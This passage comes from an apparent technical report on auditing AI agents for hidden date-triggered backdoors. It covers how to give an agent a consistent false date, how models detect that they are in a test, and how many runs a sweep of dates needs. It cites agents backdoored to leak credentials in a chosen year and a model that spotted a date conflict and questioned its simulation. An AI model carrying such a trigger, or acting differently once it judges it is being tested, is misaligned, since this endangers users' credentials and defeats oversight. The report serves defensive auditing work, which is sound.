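Fine-tuning moved the declarative year to within a year of every target, but it had no visible effect on tense for the four past targets. The associative year was 2020 for all of them, so the near match at 2017 is not evidence of a shift. For the three later targets up to 2058, the associative year moved forward, reaching 2050 when the target was 2058, but for 2223 it was only 2022. Even for 2058, where fine-tuning moved the point at which the tense first changed, the tenses fit the target very badly overall, with a score of 1.52, the worst of any method.

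Editing the model with ROME changed the declarative year to each target, but the year implied by the model's verb tense stayed between 2020 and 2023. Editing it with MEMIT brought the associative year within six years of all eight targets and matched five exactly, but the model still answered 2022 or 2023 when asked the year.

A plausible explanation is that the model stores a separate association between each year and a tense. When it continues "In 2019 there", it may recall that 2019 goes with the past tense, much as it recalls that Paris goes with France. It would then have no stored "now" to overwrite, and changing the tense it uses would mean changing the association for each year. This fits the success of MEMIT and the researchers' finding that the tense task resembles factual recall.

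The researchers evaluated the two edits separately, so their results do not show whether both would work together in the same copy of a model. Editing also requires access to the weights, and it slightly alters the model that the auditor set out to test. If a trigger failed to appear, the edit might have disabled it.

### Which year would a hidden trigger follow?

These experiments show that a model can report a false date while part of its processing keeps the old one, but they do not rule out that a false date could set off a trigger. The agents in *SilentCall* leaked credentials when the system date reached the chosen year, so a stated date can activate some planted triggers. Those triggers may depend on the characters of the date or on the year the model would name. A pattern that a model absorbed from ordinary text might depend on the same associations as tense. Nobody has shown whether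 a hidden trigger would depend on the year the model reports or the year that part of its processing keeps.

Researchers could use these edits to test whether a trigger depends on the named year or the tense. They could train a model to misbehave harmlessly from a certain year onward, then change only the named year in one copy of the model and only the tense in another. If the behavior appeared only in the first copy, the trigger would seem to depend on the named year. They would need to repeat the experiment with triggers trained in several ways, since a trigger learned from dated system prompts may work differently from one learned from news stories.

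An auditor can measure both years under each false date. The auditor can get the first by asking the model for the year. For the second, the auditor can read the verb probabilities or, if the provider does not reveal them, have the model complete "In 2026 there" many times and count the tenses. If only the year the model names shifts with the false date, a sweep of dates that finds no triggered behavior is weaker evidence that the model has no trigger. Even if both years shift, that would not prove that the model believes the date, since a model may reject even a true one.

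### Estimating the date from events

Without a date in its context, a model could try to infer the year from the latest events in its training data. The Olmo 2 models did this badly. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked them about 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics and the name of the British prime minister, and checked by hand when each answer would have been correct. The base models gave an answer that was current at the 2023 cutoff for 4% of prompts, an outdated answer for 81%, and an invented one for the rest. The fine-tuned versions gave a current answer for 25% and declined to answer 54%.

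In a related test, the researchers replaced the year in the tense prompt with a well-known event, as in "During the Paris climate talks, there". If the models had connected each event with its date, the past tense should have become less likely for later events. The past tense stayed the most likely choice even for the 2028 Olympics. Larger models may do better, but they can also make mistakes about when facts held. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Khodja, Bechet and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models could tell the correct dates for a past fact from incorrect ones. The best model did this perfectly for only 11% of the facts.

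Much of a model's training text is older than its cutoff suggests. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Dated Data*, using 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, each in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023. They calculated each model's perplexity on every version, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

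The open model RedPajama had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data were versions from before 2023. Recent web scrapes still contain many old copies of articles, and the filters that remove duplicates miss copies with small differences. Models whose developers deliberately repeated one dated copy of Wikipedia in the training data showed a sharp effective cutoff at the month of that copy.

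Van Adrichem and colleagues compared their tense test with this perplexity method. The perplexity method's estimates of the training cutoff were off by 2.71 years on average, compared with 0.85 years for the tense test. *Dated Data* aimed to find the version of a source that a model knows best, which can be much older than the newest text in its training data, so the larger error does not mean that the method failed.

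A more direct way to find a model's cutoff is to ask it about news from different dates and see where its answers stop being right. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out. They scored each model's answers from 0 to 2 and used a statistical method to find the dates at which its average score dropped.

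The results often differed from the developer's stated cutoff or the model's own answer. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the questions indicated a cutoff of September 2023, while the company declared July 2024 and the model's answer was September 2021. For xAI's Grok-4, the measured drop in late 2024 matched the company's date, but the model's answer was a year too early. If a model estimates today's date from its cutoff, an error like this will carry over into the estimate.

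Some models have no single cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developer may have added a limited amount of newer text after the main training. But the model declined to answer 47% of questions about the middle period, so part of the drop could reflect caution about recent events rather than ignorance of them.

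*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes two more ways in which newer information can reach a model after its stated cutoff. Developers may collect examples of preferred answers later than the main training data, and the system prompt may mention recent events. The release date is the only firm limit on how recent the information in a model's weights can be, and developers can still change the system prompt after release.

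Auditors need to know the cutoff because it determines which false dates a model can contradict from its own knowledge. A date before the cutoff conflicts with events the model has read about, and telling it to ignore those events may not remove the conflict. A later date doesn't create this problem. Since a model's knowledge may taper off gradually, an auditor who wants to avoid contradictions should choose dates after the model's release rather than rely on the declared cutoff.

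In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) also tried to find a model's "present", by having 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. Larger models tended to distinguish most sharply between years near a reference point and to treat distant years as more alike, much as people do. The estimated reference year was 2024 for GPT-4o but 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers warn that other properties of the numbers affect these estimates. Van Adrichem and colleagues' tense test gave 2022 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a year much closer to that model's December 2023 cutoff.

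### Whether agents notice time passing

A trigger can also depend on elapsed time. The Kama Sutra worm, for example, waited 30 minutes before checking the date. To act on a delay, an agent needs a way to tell how long it has been running or waiting.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) distinguishes between time spent waiting and time spent writing. A model does no computation while it waits for a user's reply, so it can't detect whether the reply took a minute or a month. While it writes, it could in principle estimate the elapsed time from the number of tokens it has produced, if it had information about its own speed. Otherwise, it depends on clock signals in its context.

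A model given those signals may still not use them. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of conversations in which an agent has looked something up and the user later asks about it again. Repeating the earlier answer may be fine after a few seconds, but after several hours the agent needs to look up a stock price again, though not the radius of the Earth. The researchers varied the delay before the final question and asked people whether the agent should look again. They kept the 3,016 cases on which people largely agreed.

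They then tested 18 models, with and without a timestamp on every message. Their score averages a model's accuracy on cases that needed a new lookup with its accuracy on cases that did not, so guessing gives 50%. The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model reached 65% with them. Most models looked things up more often in both kinds of cases when given timestamps, but they should have done so only where the information might have changed.

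The models also looked things up more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues suggest that models use the number of turns as a rough substitute for elapsed time. In six Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning, fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts contained a timestamp. Small open models improved greatly after training on part of the dataset, so models can learn to use timestamps better.

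*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found a similar contrast between turns and clock time. Pairs of agents negotiating the terms of a job nearly always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. Under a real-time limit, they often did substantially better when told the time remaining at each turn than when told only the total at the start.

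The newest models can keep time well when they have a clock, but they differ greatly in how often they do. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods of about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in 4%. Fable often did most of its thinking before it looked at a clock. On one question with a limit of 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes, then checked the time to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

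*AgentTime* asked agents how long a finished task had taken, which is its most useful test for auditors. With the full session record in view, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, the factor was 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Agents can evidently work out elapsed time from cues in the record and are much worse at it without them.

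The size of that effect depends on the tasks. Much of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions, and without those the factors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The researchers removed the models' hidden reasoning along with the time cues, so missing timestamps may not be the only cause of the larger errors. When an agent answers a question mainly by thinking, its reasoning may be the best evidence of how long it took.

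Every session that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined in an earlier part of the study contained some clue to the time. Test programs printed how long they had run, file listings gave dates, and agents sometimes wrote down how long they expected a step to take. Many agents searched their own records for clock readings when asked for an estimate. An auditor who wants an agent to perceive a three-hour delay must therefore make these records match it.

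False timestamps can also affect the software an agent uses. *AgentTime* reports that some agents' submitted files were accidentally dated January 1, 1970, and 14 of 47 submissions then failed to build because a common Python packaging tool rejects dates before 1980. In an audit, a failure like that could be mistaken for a change in the agent's behavior.

Changing timestamps may not be enough to simulate a delay if a model estimates elapsed time partly from the length of the conversation. To separate these effects, an auditor can first increase the time between messages without changing the conversation, then add turns without changing the total elapsed time. A behavior that appears only in the second test may depend on the amount of text or the number of steps, and changing the clock alone would not reveal it.

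## Giving an agent a consistent false date

To see how an agent would behave in 2028, an auditor has to change or remove every sign of the real date that the agent is likely to encounter. Some of these are easy to change, but others belong to people the auditor doesn't control.

### The clock signals an agent meets

The system prompt is the easiest signal to control, because the auditor usually writes it and can replace the date. Indirect clues to the real date may remain, such as the name of a recent product or a policy that "took effect last month".

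A clock tool is nearly as easy to fake, because the auditor can substitute one that returns the false time. The false clock has to keep running, since a tool that returns the same minute on every call would look broken. *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a feature that makes this simpler in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex can add the current time to the model's context at regular intervals, and the model can request it at any point. The time normally comes from the computer, but a setting lets a connected program supply it. Subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of its work, use the same source. The feature was still in alpha testing in August 2026.

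An auditor can change both the date a file was last modified and the date that the version-control system Git stores with every commit, or saved set of changes. Git calculates each commit's identifier partly from its date, so changing the date also changes the identifier and breaks any reference to the old one. Shifting the whole history by a number of days that isn't a multiple of seven changes the weekday of every commit, which can move Friday's work to Sunday. Dates written inside files, such as logs and release notes, need separate edits.

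Software versions give a rougher estimate of the date. The auditor can fake a past date by installing the versions people used then, but faking a future one would require inventing releases or keeping the agent from looking for them. A new version of Python comes out every October, so a package index with nothing newer than 2026 would look wrong in June 2028.

Network connections reveal the date in two ways. A website proves its identity with a certificate that is valid between two dates, and web servers normally include the current time in a header on each reply. If the auditor sets the agent's computer clock ahead by eighteen months, today's certificates appear to have expired and connections fail. The auditor can send the traffic through a proxy, a program between the agent and the network, that issues new certificates and rewrites the headers. The new certificates will name an unfamiliar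 issuer, but this is a weak clue that something is wrong, because many companies inspect their employees' traffic in the same way.

Search results and live websites are harder to match to the false date, because they contain dates, news and prices that the auditor did not write. An auditor can replace them with archived pages for a past date or invented pages for a future date. Archived pages often have broken links, and invented pages may contradict each other.

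Other agents are even harder to keep consistent with the false date if somebody else runs them, because they have their own clocks and may mention the real date without being asked. The auditor can give every agent inside the test the same false clock but has to block or imitate agents outside it, and some signals cannot be forged.

The date that a model's provider inserts does not fit this order, because the provider could change it easily but an auditor who reaches the model through the provider's interface may not be able to.

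### The conflict in Andon Labs' simulation

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, ran into this problem in September 2025. Its simulation was set on August 10, 2026. In *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, the company's Lukas Petersson explained that OpenAI's interface had begun giving GPT-5 models the real date as well.

GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, detected the discrepancy. Its reasoning mentioned "a conflict with the user's stated date of August 10, 2026" and gave its system date as September 17, 2025. It concluded that it could continue but should ask the user whether to simulate starting from the later date. In other excerpts, its reasoning described the simulation as seeming simplified, because suppliers would accept payment by bank details and deliver to storage. It also mentioned a $2 daily fee that "the simulation will automatically deduct".

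Petersson concluded that once a model knows it is in a simulation, it starts to question other parts of the simulation. The excerpts fit that explanation but do not establish it. There was no comparison run in which the dates agreed, so the model might have found the suppliers too simple even without the conflict. The excerpts show that the model saw both dates and treated the provider's date as its own.

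One reader asked why Andon Labs did not put the current date into the simulation each time. The company had considered this, but it wanted to run the same test on later models. It chose a future date so that newer models' training data would not cover events after it. That date, August 10, 2026, has now passed. It is still later than the April 30, 2026 cutoff listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but some future model's training data will cover it.

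A developer at OpenAI asked whether a setting to override the date would help, and promised to seriously consider offering one. The developer mainly worried that many small options would together make the interface confusing. When Andon Labs asked again, the answer was "Unfortunately not soon". The team responsible was mostly in favor but had other priorities.

OpenAI does not seem to have added an override since. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists none up to November 5, 2026. On October 30, OpenAI added an option to its Agents API, an interface for building agents, that periodically reminds models of the current time. The option is off by default, and it adds a clock signal but does not let the auditor replace one.

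### Which providers insert a date

OpenAI was adding text to developers' prompts before GPT-5. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, an employee confirmed that the company appended a sentence about the training cutoff for GPT-4o mini. Without it, the model was more likely to make mistakes about the past year's events, and OpenAI did not want to rely on every developer reading the documentation.

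GPT-5 also received the current date, and Willison's *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (2025) found that a developer's own system prompt did not replace it. OpenAI later documented the practice in *Using GPT-5.5*, which tells developers they can leave out the date because the model already has it in UTC. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* does not include this advice, so an auditor has to test whether the GPT-6 models receive a date.

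Text inserted into the prompt can also be wrong. In the forum post *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin found that OpenAI's hidden prompt for GPT-5.4 gave the model the current date and a training cutoff of June 2024, although the documented cutoff was August 31, 2025. An auditor who asked the model for its cutoff would have gotten a date 14 months too early.

There is less evidence about other providers. Petersson wrote in 2025 that only OpenAI's interface supplied the date. Users in a Google forum thread, *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, also thought that Google's does not, but they had checked only informally. Companies that build agent platforms on top of these models also add dates. Fish Audio inserts the real date by default but lets customers turn this off, for example when a role-play agent has a fictional date. Algolia inserts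 the date only if the customer asks. An auditor therefore needs to test the finished product as well as the model.

The basic test is to ask the model for the date in a request that doesn't contain one. A model could guess the right year from its training, so the auditor should check whether it gives the exact day and repeat the question on another day. The auditor should then rerun the test with each tool attached, because a tool can supply a date.

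### Which of two dates a model accepts

The forum post *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a February 2026 test in which a developer told four models to behave as though the date were February 6 and then asked each for the date. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models answered February 6. GPT-5 mini answered February 12, the real date, and explained that it had followed a system message that conflicted with the developer's instruction.

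With one reported answer from each model, the firmest result is that GPT-5 mini gave its provider's date priority over the false one, as it had for Andon Labs. The other three models appeared to accept the false date, but the Gemini models may never have seen a second date, and the test does not show whether GPT-5.2 received the real date and disregarded it.

*Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, a more careful report from August 2026, isolates the effect of a tool. A developer in Colombia gave GPT-5.6 Luna the local date, Thursday, August 13, and asked what day it was. The model answered correctly. The developer then attached OpenAI's own web search tool and asked again. The model did not use the tool, but it answered Friday, August 14, which was the date in UTC. The input had grown from 61 tokens to 4,497. When asked whether its context contained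 another date, the model quoted a sentence that the developer had not written.

The developer tried stating that the local date was authoritative, repeating it after the question, moving it to a different field, giving the time zone in two ways, allowing more reasoning and switching to an older version of the tool. The model still answered with the UTC date every time, so stronger wording is unlikely to help an auditor while this tool is attached. The same model accepted the developer's date without the tool, so auditors would do better to leave the tool out and supply their own search tool, whose results they can also control.

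If the auditor cannot remove the real date, they can get the provider's help or test another model. If they run an open model on their own computers, no outside company can add text to the prompt.

### Past dates and future dates

For a past date, an auditor can use genuine software, news and archived websites. But the model may have been trained on text about later events, which can reveal that the date is false. For example, an agent whose clock reads January 2020 may see only real pages from that month, even though its training data describes the pandemic that closed offices around the world soon afterwards.

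When the false date is in the future, the model has no memory that contradicts it, but the auditor has to invent supporting material, such as the news and software releases of 2028. One commenter on the Andon Labs post argued that this problem will be hard to escape because an agent in real use can find the date online, and a model can predict this during testing. The model could therefore treat a missing internet connection as a sign of a test, and it could search an invented internet for inconsistencies. The argument is strongest for agents that normally browse the web. Many companies run coding agents on closed networks, where a missing connection is normal.

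If the false date falls between the model's training cutoff and the present, an auditor can use real news and software that the model has probably not read about. For GPT-6 Astra in December 2026, that period is about seven months. Dates in this period are useful for checking whether a false clock works at all, but they cannot reveal a trigger set for 2027.

### Telling a model to forget what came later

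An auditor who needs a date before the model's cutoff can tell the model to act as if its knowledge ended on that date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* with three kinds of question. Some asked directly about facts, such as who was the US president in 2022. Others asked what a word meant at the time, such as "TikTok", which in about 2010 suggested the sound of a clock. The third kind asked about something that a later event had changed. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

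The instruction worked on about 82.5% of the factual questions and 70% of the word meanings, but on only 19.2% of the questions about indirect effects. The last figure matters most for an agent, because in ordinary work its knowledge of the pandemic may affect its plans even though nobody asks about it.

Models trained to reason before answering did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72%, depending on the wording of the instruction, and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which do not reason first, succeeded on about 20% at most.

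The rates also depend heavily on the choice of questions. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same instruction, and GPT-4o changed its answer on 57% of the indirect questions, compared with 14% in the earlier study. The difference may be partly because the 2026 study kept only questions that all its models answered correctly without a cutoff.

Asai and colleagues then had the model first restate its cutoff in a short sentence and recall some relevant facts with their years. GPT-4o chose the correct answer to 66% of the indirect questions this way, up from 51%. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead reduced the figure to 25%. The researchers suspect that open-ended reasoning leads the model to recall the later facts. Reasoning models nonetheless did better, perhaps because their training taught them to keep track of a condition as they reason.

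The distance between the cutoff and the event also matters. Asai and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. With the plain instruction, the model correctly said the event had not occurred 67% of the time when the cutoff was in the same year and 75% when it was nine years earlier. With both recall steps, the rate was about 90% at every distance.

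Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, found a much larger effect of distance over shorter periods. They gave models a false date and asked for the exact date of an unpredictable later event, such as a disaster. They counted only events that the model could date correctly without the false date, so a correct answer meant that later knowledge had leaked. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the leakage rate when the prompt only stated the false date, and the second is the rate when the prompt also told the model not to use later information.

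| Model | Event one week later | One month later | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% / 38.0% | 34.0% / 9.5% | 12.1% / 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% / 26.7% | 34.8% / 5.3% | 27.9% / 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% / 97.7% | 96.6% / 94.4% | 86.1% / 71.7% |

A date just before a famous event is therefore a poor choice for a test. The questions may exaggerate the problem, because asking when a disaster happened implies that it already has, which contradicts the false date. The models are also two years old, and newer ones may follow the instruction better.

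Another test by Liu and colleagues shows that a model can avoid leaks without behaving as it would have at the earlier date. They asked for a company's share price a year after the false date and counted a leak if the answer was within 3% of the real price. Telling GPT-4o not to use later information cut its leak rate from 87% to 7%. But the average gap between its predictions and those of human analysts grew from about $72 to $491, so it was still not forecasting like someone living at that date.

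All these instructions also give the model evidence that the real date is later. Telling it to ignore everything after 2020, for example, implies that 2020 has passed. An auditor may therefore miss a trigger that depends on the model's belief about the date, even if the model follows the instruction well.

### Search tools with a date limit

A search tool that excludes results after a set date removes one source of later information. Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) built one for *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* by adding a date setting to Google's search interface. They hid half or three quarters of the words in the abstracts of papers that reported scientific breakthroughs and asked agents to fill them in. The agents could search the web as it stood three years before publication, at publication or three years after.

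The end date affected how closely the completed abstracts matched the originals, but less so for the more capable models. When a search returned little of use, the agents relied on the model's existing knowledge. A date limit therefore restricts what the agent can look up, but the model may still have memorized the paper.

Search results can also reveal the real date. A search engine may list a page under the date it first appeared, even if the page has since been edited or shows today's headlines in a sidebar. Archived copies are safer. Liu and colleagues used the saved version of each Wikipedia page closest to their cutoff to decide what a model could have known then, and an auditor could give an agent the same kind of copy. Date limits also work only for past dates, because a search engine has no pages from 2028 to return.

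### Moving a coding agent forward eighteen months

Suppose an auditor on December 5, 2026 wants to see how Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Astra, would behave on Monday, June 5, 2028. This is difficult because the software, news and other people's work from the eighteen months in between do not exist yet.

The auditor can avoid inventing most of the dated evidence by choosing the right task. Suppose a company asks the agent to repair a program that runs on a closed network and that nobody has changed since the middle of 2025. The files and the Git history can then keep their real dates. Under the true date the project has been idle for about a year and a half, and under the false one for three years. Neither gap would be unusual, and both runs can use identical files.

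The agent works on a virtual machine whose clock the auditor sets to noon UTC on June 5. Codex has to reach OpenAI's servers, but their certificates would appear expired on this machine. The auditor therefore sends Codex's requests through a relay on a computer with the correct time. The relay can also keep a copy of everything Codex sends, which makes several of the checks easier.

| Signal | What the auditor changes | Check |
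|---|---|---|
| Provider's date | Leaves OpenAI's web search and optional time reminders off | Ask the model for the date in a request that contains none, on two different days |
| System prompt and other context | Replaces every current date with June 5, 2028 | Search the relay's copy of a full request for other dates |
| Codex's clock | Has the connected program supply noon on June 5 and count forward | Read the clock twice, ten minutes apart, then once from a subagent |
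| Computer's clock | Sets the virtual machine to the same time and turns off synchronization | Create a file and compare its timestamp with Codex's clock |
| Files and Git history | Keeps the project's real dates and deletes files left over from setting up the test | List the most recently changed files and commits |
| Software versions | Keeps the old packages and blocks the public package index | Try to install a newer version |
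| Certificates and headers | Issues new certificates for internal sites and corrects the time in their replies | Fetch a page and compare its dates with the computer's clock |
| Search and websites | Blocks public sites and provides no search tool | Try several addresses from inside the machine |
| Other agents and people | Gives every agent the same clock and dates all messages to match | Ask each agent for the date in a trial run |

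If GPT-6 Astra gives the real date in the first check, when nothing in the request contains it, the auditor cannot remove the conflict with the false date. The test then cannot go ahead in this form.

Codex's own clock needs the time in seconds since the start of 1970, which for noon on June 5, 2028 is 1,843,819,200. According to Vaughan, Codex stops with an error if it cannot get the time. A failed connection therefore will not restore the real date without the auditor noticing.

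Setting that clock alone would not be enough, because a change to the Codex software titled *feat: add local date/timezone to turn environment context* puts the local date and time zone into the text the model sees, separately from the clock reminders. If the computer kept its real date, the model could receive 2026 from one part of Codex and 2028 from another. Even if both clocks were right, the two dates could differ by a day because of time zones, since 10 p.m. in California is already the next day in UTC. Setting the machine to UTC avoids this.

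It may still look odd to the model that a company is using it two years after its training ended, and the auditor can hide this only by choosing an earlier date. The closed network and the relay could also affect the agent's work. To separate these effects from the date's, the auditor can run the same task on the same machine with every clock set to December 5, 2026.

Before either run, the auditor can open a separate session and ask the agent to work out today's date from everything it can find and list its evidence. If the agent mentions anything from late 2026 as current, the auditor has missed a signal. The session has to be separate because the question would draw the agent's attention to the date.

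## Choosing which dates to test and reading the results

Once an agent's surroundings consistently show a false date, the auditor still has to decide which dates to try, how often to run each task, and how large a difference to treat as evidence. The effect of a date is the difference between the probability of a behavior on that date and its probability on a baseline date, with the task held fixed:

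effect of date *d* = *P*(behavior | date *d*) − *P*(behavior | baseline date).

The baseline is usually the real date. If an expense-claims agent has a 10% probability of leaking passwords in a run dated 2027 and a 0% probability in a run dated 2026, the effect of the 2027 date is 10 percentage points. The auditor has to estimate these probabilities from repeated runs.

### How many runs each date needs

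If a behavior appears with probability *p* in each run under the right date, one run misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a behavior that appears in 10% of runs, it takes 29 runs to raise this chance above 95%.

The model may also reject the false date in some runs. If it accepts the date in a share *a* of runs, at random and independently of everything else, the behavior appears with probability *ap*, so *ap* replaces *p* in the formula. The table gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

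| How often the behavior appears when the model accepts the date | Runs if the model always accepts it | Runs if the model accepts it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 11 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The agents in *SilentCall* leaked credentials at least 99.6% of the time, so one run in the right year would almost certainly have exposed them. A rarer behavior could go unnoticed in a short test. After 29 clean runs, an auditor can rule out only rates above about 10%, with 95% confidence. After *n* clean runs, that limit is roughly 3/*n*.

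The formula assumes that each run gives the model a new chance to misbehave. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested six open models with the randomness in their word choice turned off, and each model gave exactly the same answers every time it was tested on the same date. Under those settings, an auditor learns no more from 29 repeats than from one. The auditor should keep the randomness that the agent has in real use, or vary details of the task between runs.

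More runs also don't help if the model rejects the date systematically. If one log file always shows the real date and the model always notices it, then *a* = 0 and no number of runs will reveal the trigger. Systematic rejection is harder to spot when it happens only on some tasks. A model might accept the date on every run of 25 tasks and reject it on every run of another 25. Its average acceptance rate would be 50%, but a thousand runs on a task where it rejects the date would find nothing. It is safer to spread the runs over many tasks and check on each one whether the model has accepted the date.

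### Searching ten years

If an auditor wants to cover 2027 to 2036, about 3,650 days, the amount of testing needed depends mainly on how long the trigger stays active.

If the behavior starts on some date and continues from then on, testing the last day of 2036 is enough to detect it. To find when it starts, the auditor tests the middle day of the period, keeps the half that must contain the start, and repeats. Twelve halvings are enough for a period of up to 4,096 days. Testing the last day and the twelve middle days, with 29 runs per date, takes 377 runs.

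This search can go wrong if the behavior has already started by a test date but doesn't appear in any of the 29 runs, which happens about 5% of the time. The auditor would then discard the half that contains the start and settle on a date that is too late. The search ends with two neighboring days, and the behavior was seen only on the later one. The answer is correct if the earlier day really is free of the behavior, so the auditor only has to retest that day. Another 44 runs would expose an error 99% of the time.

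Halving doesn't work for a trigger that switches off again. An auditor who tested the last day of 2036 would not see a behavior limited to 2028, and might stop there. To catch it, the auditor needs at least one test date inside the active period.

| When the behavior is active | Dates to test | Runs at 29 per date |
|---|---|---|
| From some date onward | 1 to detect it, 12 more to locate it | 377 |
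| One calendar year | 10 | 290 |
| One calendar month | 120 | 3,480 |
| The same day of every month | 31 | 899 |
| The same day of every year | 366 | 10,614 |
| One day only | 3,650 | 105,850 |

These numbers are for one task. If the trigger works on every task, the auditor can divide the 29 runs for each date among several tasks without adding runs. If it works on only one task out of 50, and the auditor doesn't know which, a search for a one-day trigger takes about 5.3 million runs.

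A recurring trigger takes fewer runs to find than one that fires on a single day, but only if the test includes the right dates. Testing all 31 days of January would expose a worm like Kama Sutra, which deleted files on the 3rd of every month. Testing only February would miss Klez.A, which acted on the 13th of every other month, starting in January. Dates spaced exactly a week apart all fall on the same weekday, so they can miss a trigger tied to another weekday. A trigger that depends on both the weekday and the day of the month, such as Friday the 13th, has 7 × 31 = 217 combinations. Testing them all at 29 runs each takes 6,293 runs.

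Testing the same day in every year can miss an effect specific to one full date. Zahran and colleagues found such effects in models without any planted trigger. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the date July 14 in about 50 years, from 1 to 9999. No year lowered its score on general-knowledge questions by more than 5.2 percentage points. But an automated search for dates that strongly changed the model's output found January 17, 3846, which lowered the score by 36.5 points, mostly because the model refused to answer. On July 14 of the same year, the score rose by one point. Auditors don't need to test the year 3846, but the result means that finding no effect on July 14, 2028, is weak evidence about the other days of 2028.

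### Dates combined with other conditions

A trigger may need both a date and something else in the agent's context, such as a particular kind of customer or file. If the auditor tests 50 contexts on every day, the total is again 5.3 million runs. A trigger that stays active after its start date takes far fewer runs to find. The auditor can test all 50 contexts on the last day of the period, which takes 1,450 runs, and then use the context that produced the behavior to search for the start date. Halving the range of possible dates twelve times adds 348 runs.

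This order saves nothing if the trigger lasts only one day. The auditor then has to give up complete coverage and test the dates and contexts that seem likely, such as the agent's planned launch or the end of a financial year. A clean result applies only to the combinations tested.

An auditor who can read a model's probabilities can shortlist dates more cheaply. Zahran and colleagues screened all 1,096 days from 2024 to 2026 this way. They fed each model its own baseline answers to a set of prompts and measured, token by token, how much each date changed its probabilities for what came next. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

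*D* = Σ *P*₀(*x*) log [*P*₀(*x*) / *P*_d(*x*)],

where *P*₀(*x*) and *P*_d(*x*) are the probabilities of token *x* under the baseline date and date *d*. It is zero when the date makes no difference. The model only has to read the old answer, which is much faster than writing 29 new ones.

The method could help an auditor because any departure from the usual answer must begin at some token. If a date gives the model a 10% chance of not writing a token it would otherwise be certain to write, the divergence at that token is about 0.105 with natural logarithms. Zahran and colleagues averaged over up to 128 tokens and gave early ones more weight, which could hide a brief change late in the answer. An auditor looking for a trigger should therefore also check the largest divergence at any single token.

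A large divergence is only a reason to test a date further. In 21 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the six dates with the largest divergence lowered accuracy no more than dates picked at random.

### False alarms

A long sweep will produce some striking results by chance. Suppose an agent emails a file to the wrong person in 1% of runs, whatever the date. If the auditor runs it 29 times on each date, it has a 25% chance of making the mistake at least once on any given date. Over 3,650 dates, the auditor would see the mistake on about 920.

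The standard fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the whole sweep below 5% means flagging a date only if its p-value is below 0.05/3,650, or about 0.0014%. In this example, the agent would have to make the mistake in at least 5 of the 29 runs on a date for that date to be flagged. If a trigger raised the rate to 10% on one day, the agent would reach that number only 16% of the time, so the corrected test would usually miss the trigger.

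A second round of testing works better. The auditor can keep every date with at least one sighting and give each of them 100 new runs. With about 920 dates left to compare, a date needs at least 8 sightings in its new runs to pass. A date with a 10% rate has about a 76% chance of passing both rounds, and the whole procedure takes about 198,000 runs, a little under twice the original number. The second round must count only the new runs, because the auditor selected these dates based on their first-round results.

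Zahran and colleagues found a false lead of this kind when they compared eight random dates with a baseline for six models and four benchmarks, making 192 comparisons in all. On January 10, 2024, a small model called SmolLM3 scored 9.4 points lower on general knowledge. The *p*-value, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the date had no effect, was 0.035. That would pass the usual 5% threshold on its own, but neither this loss nor any other at the eight dates remained significant after the correction.

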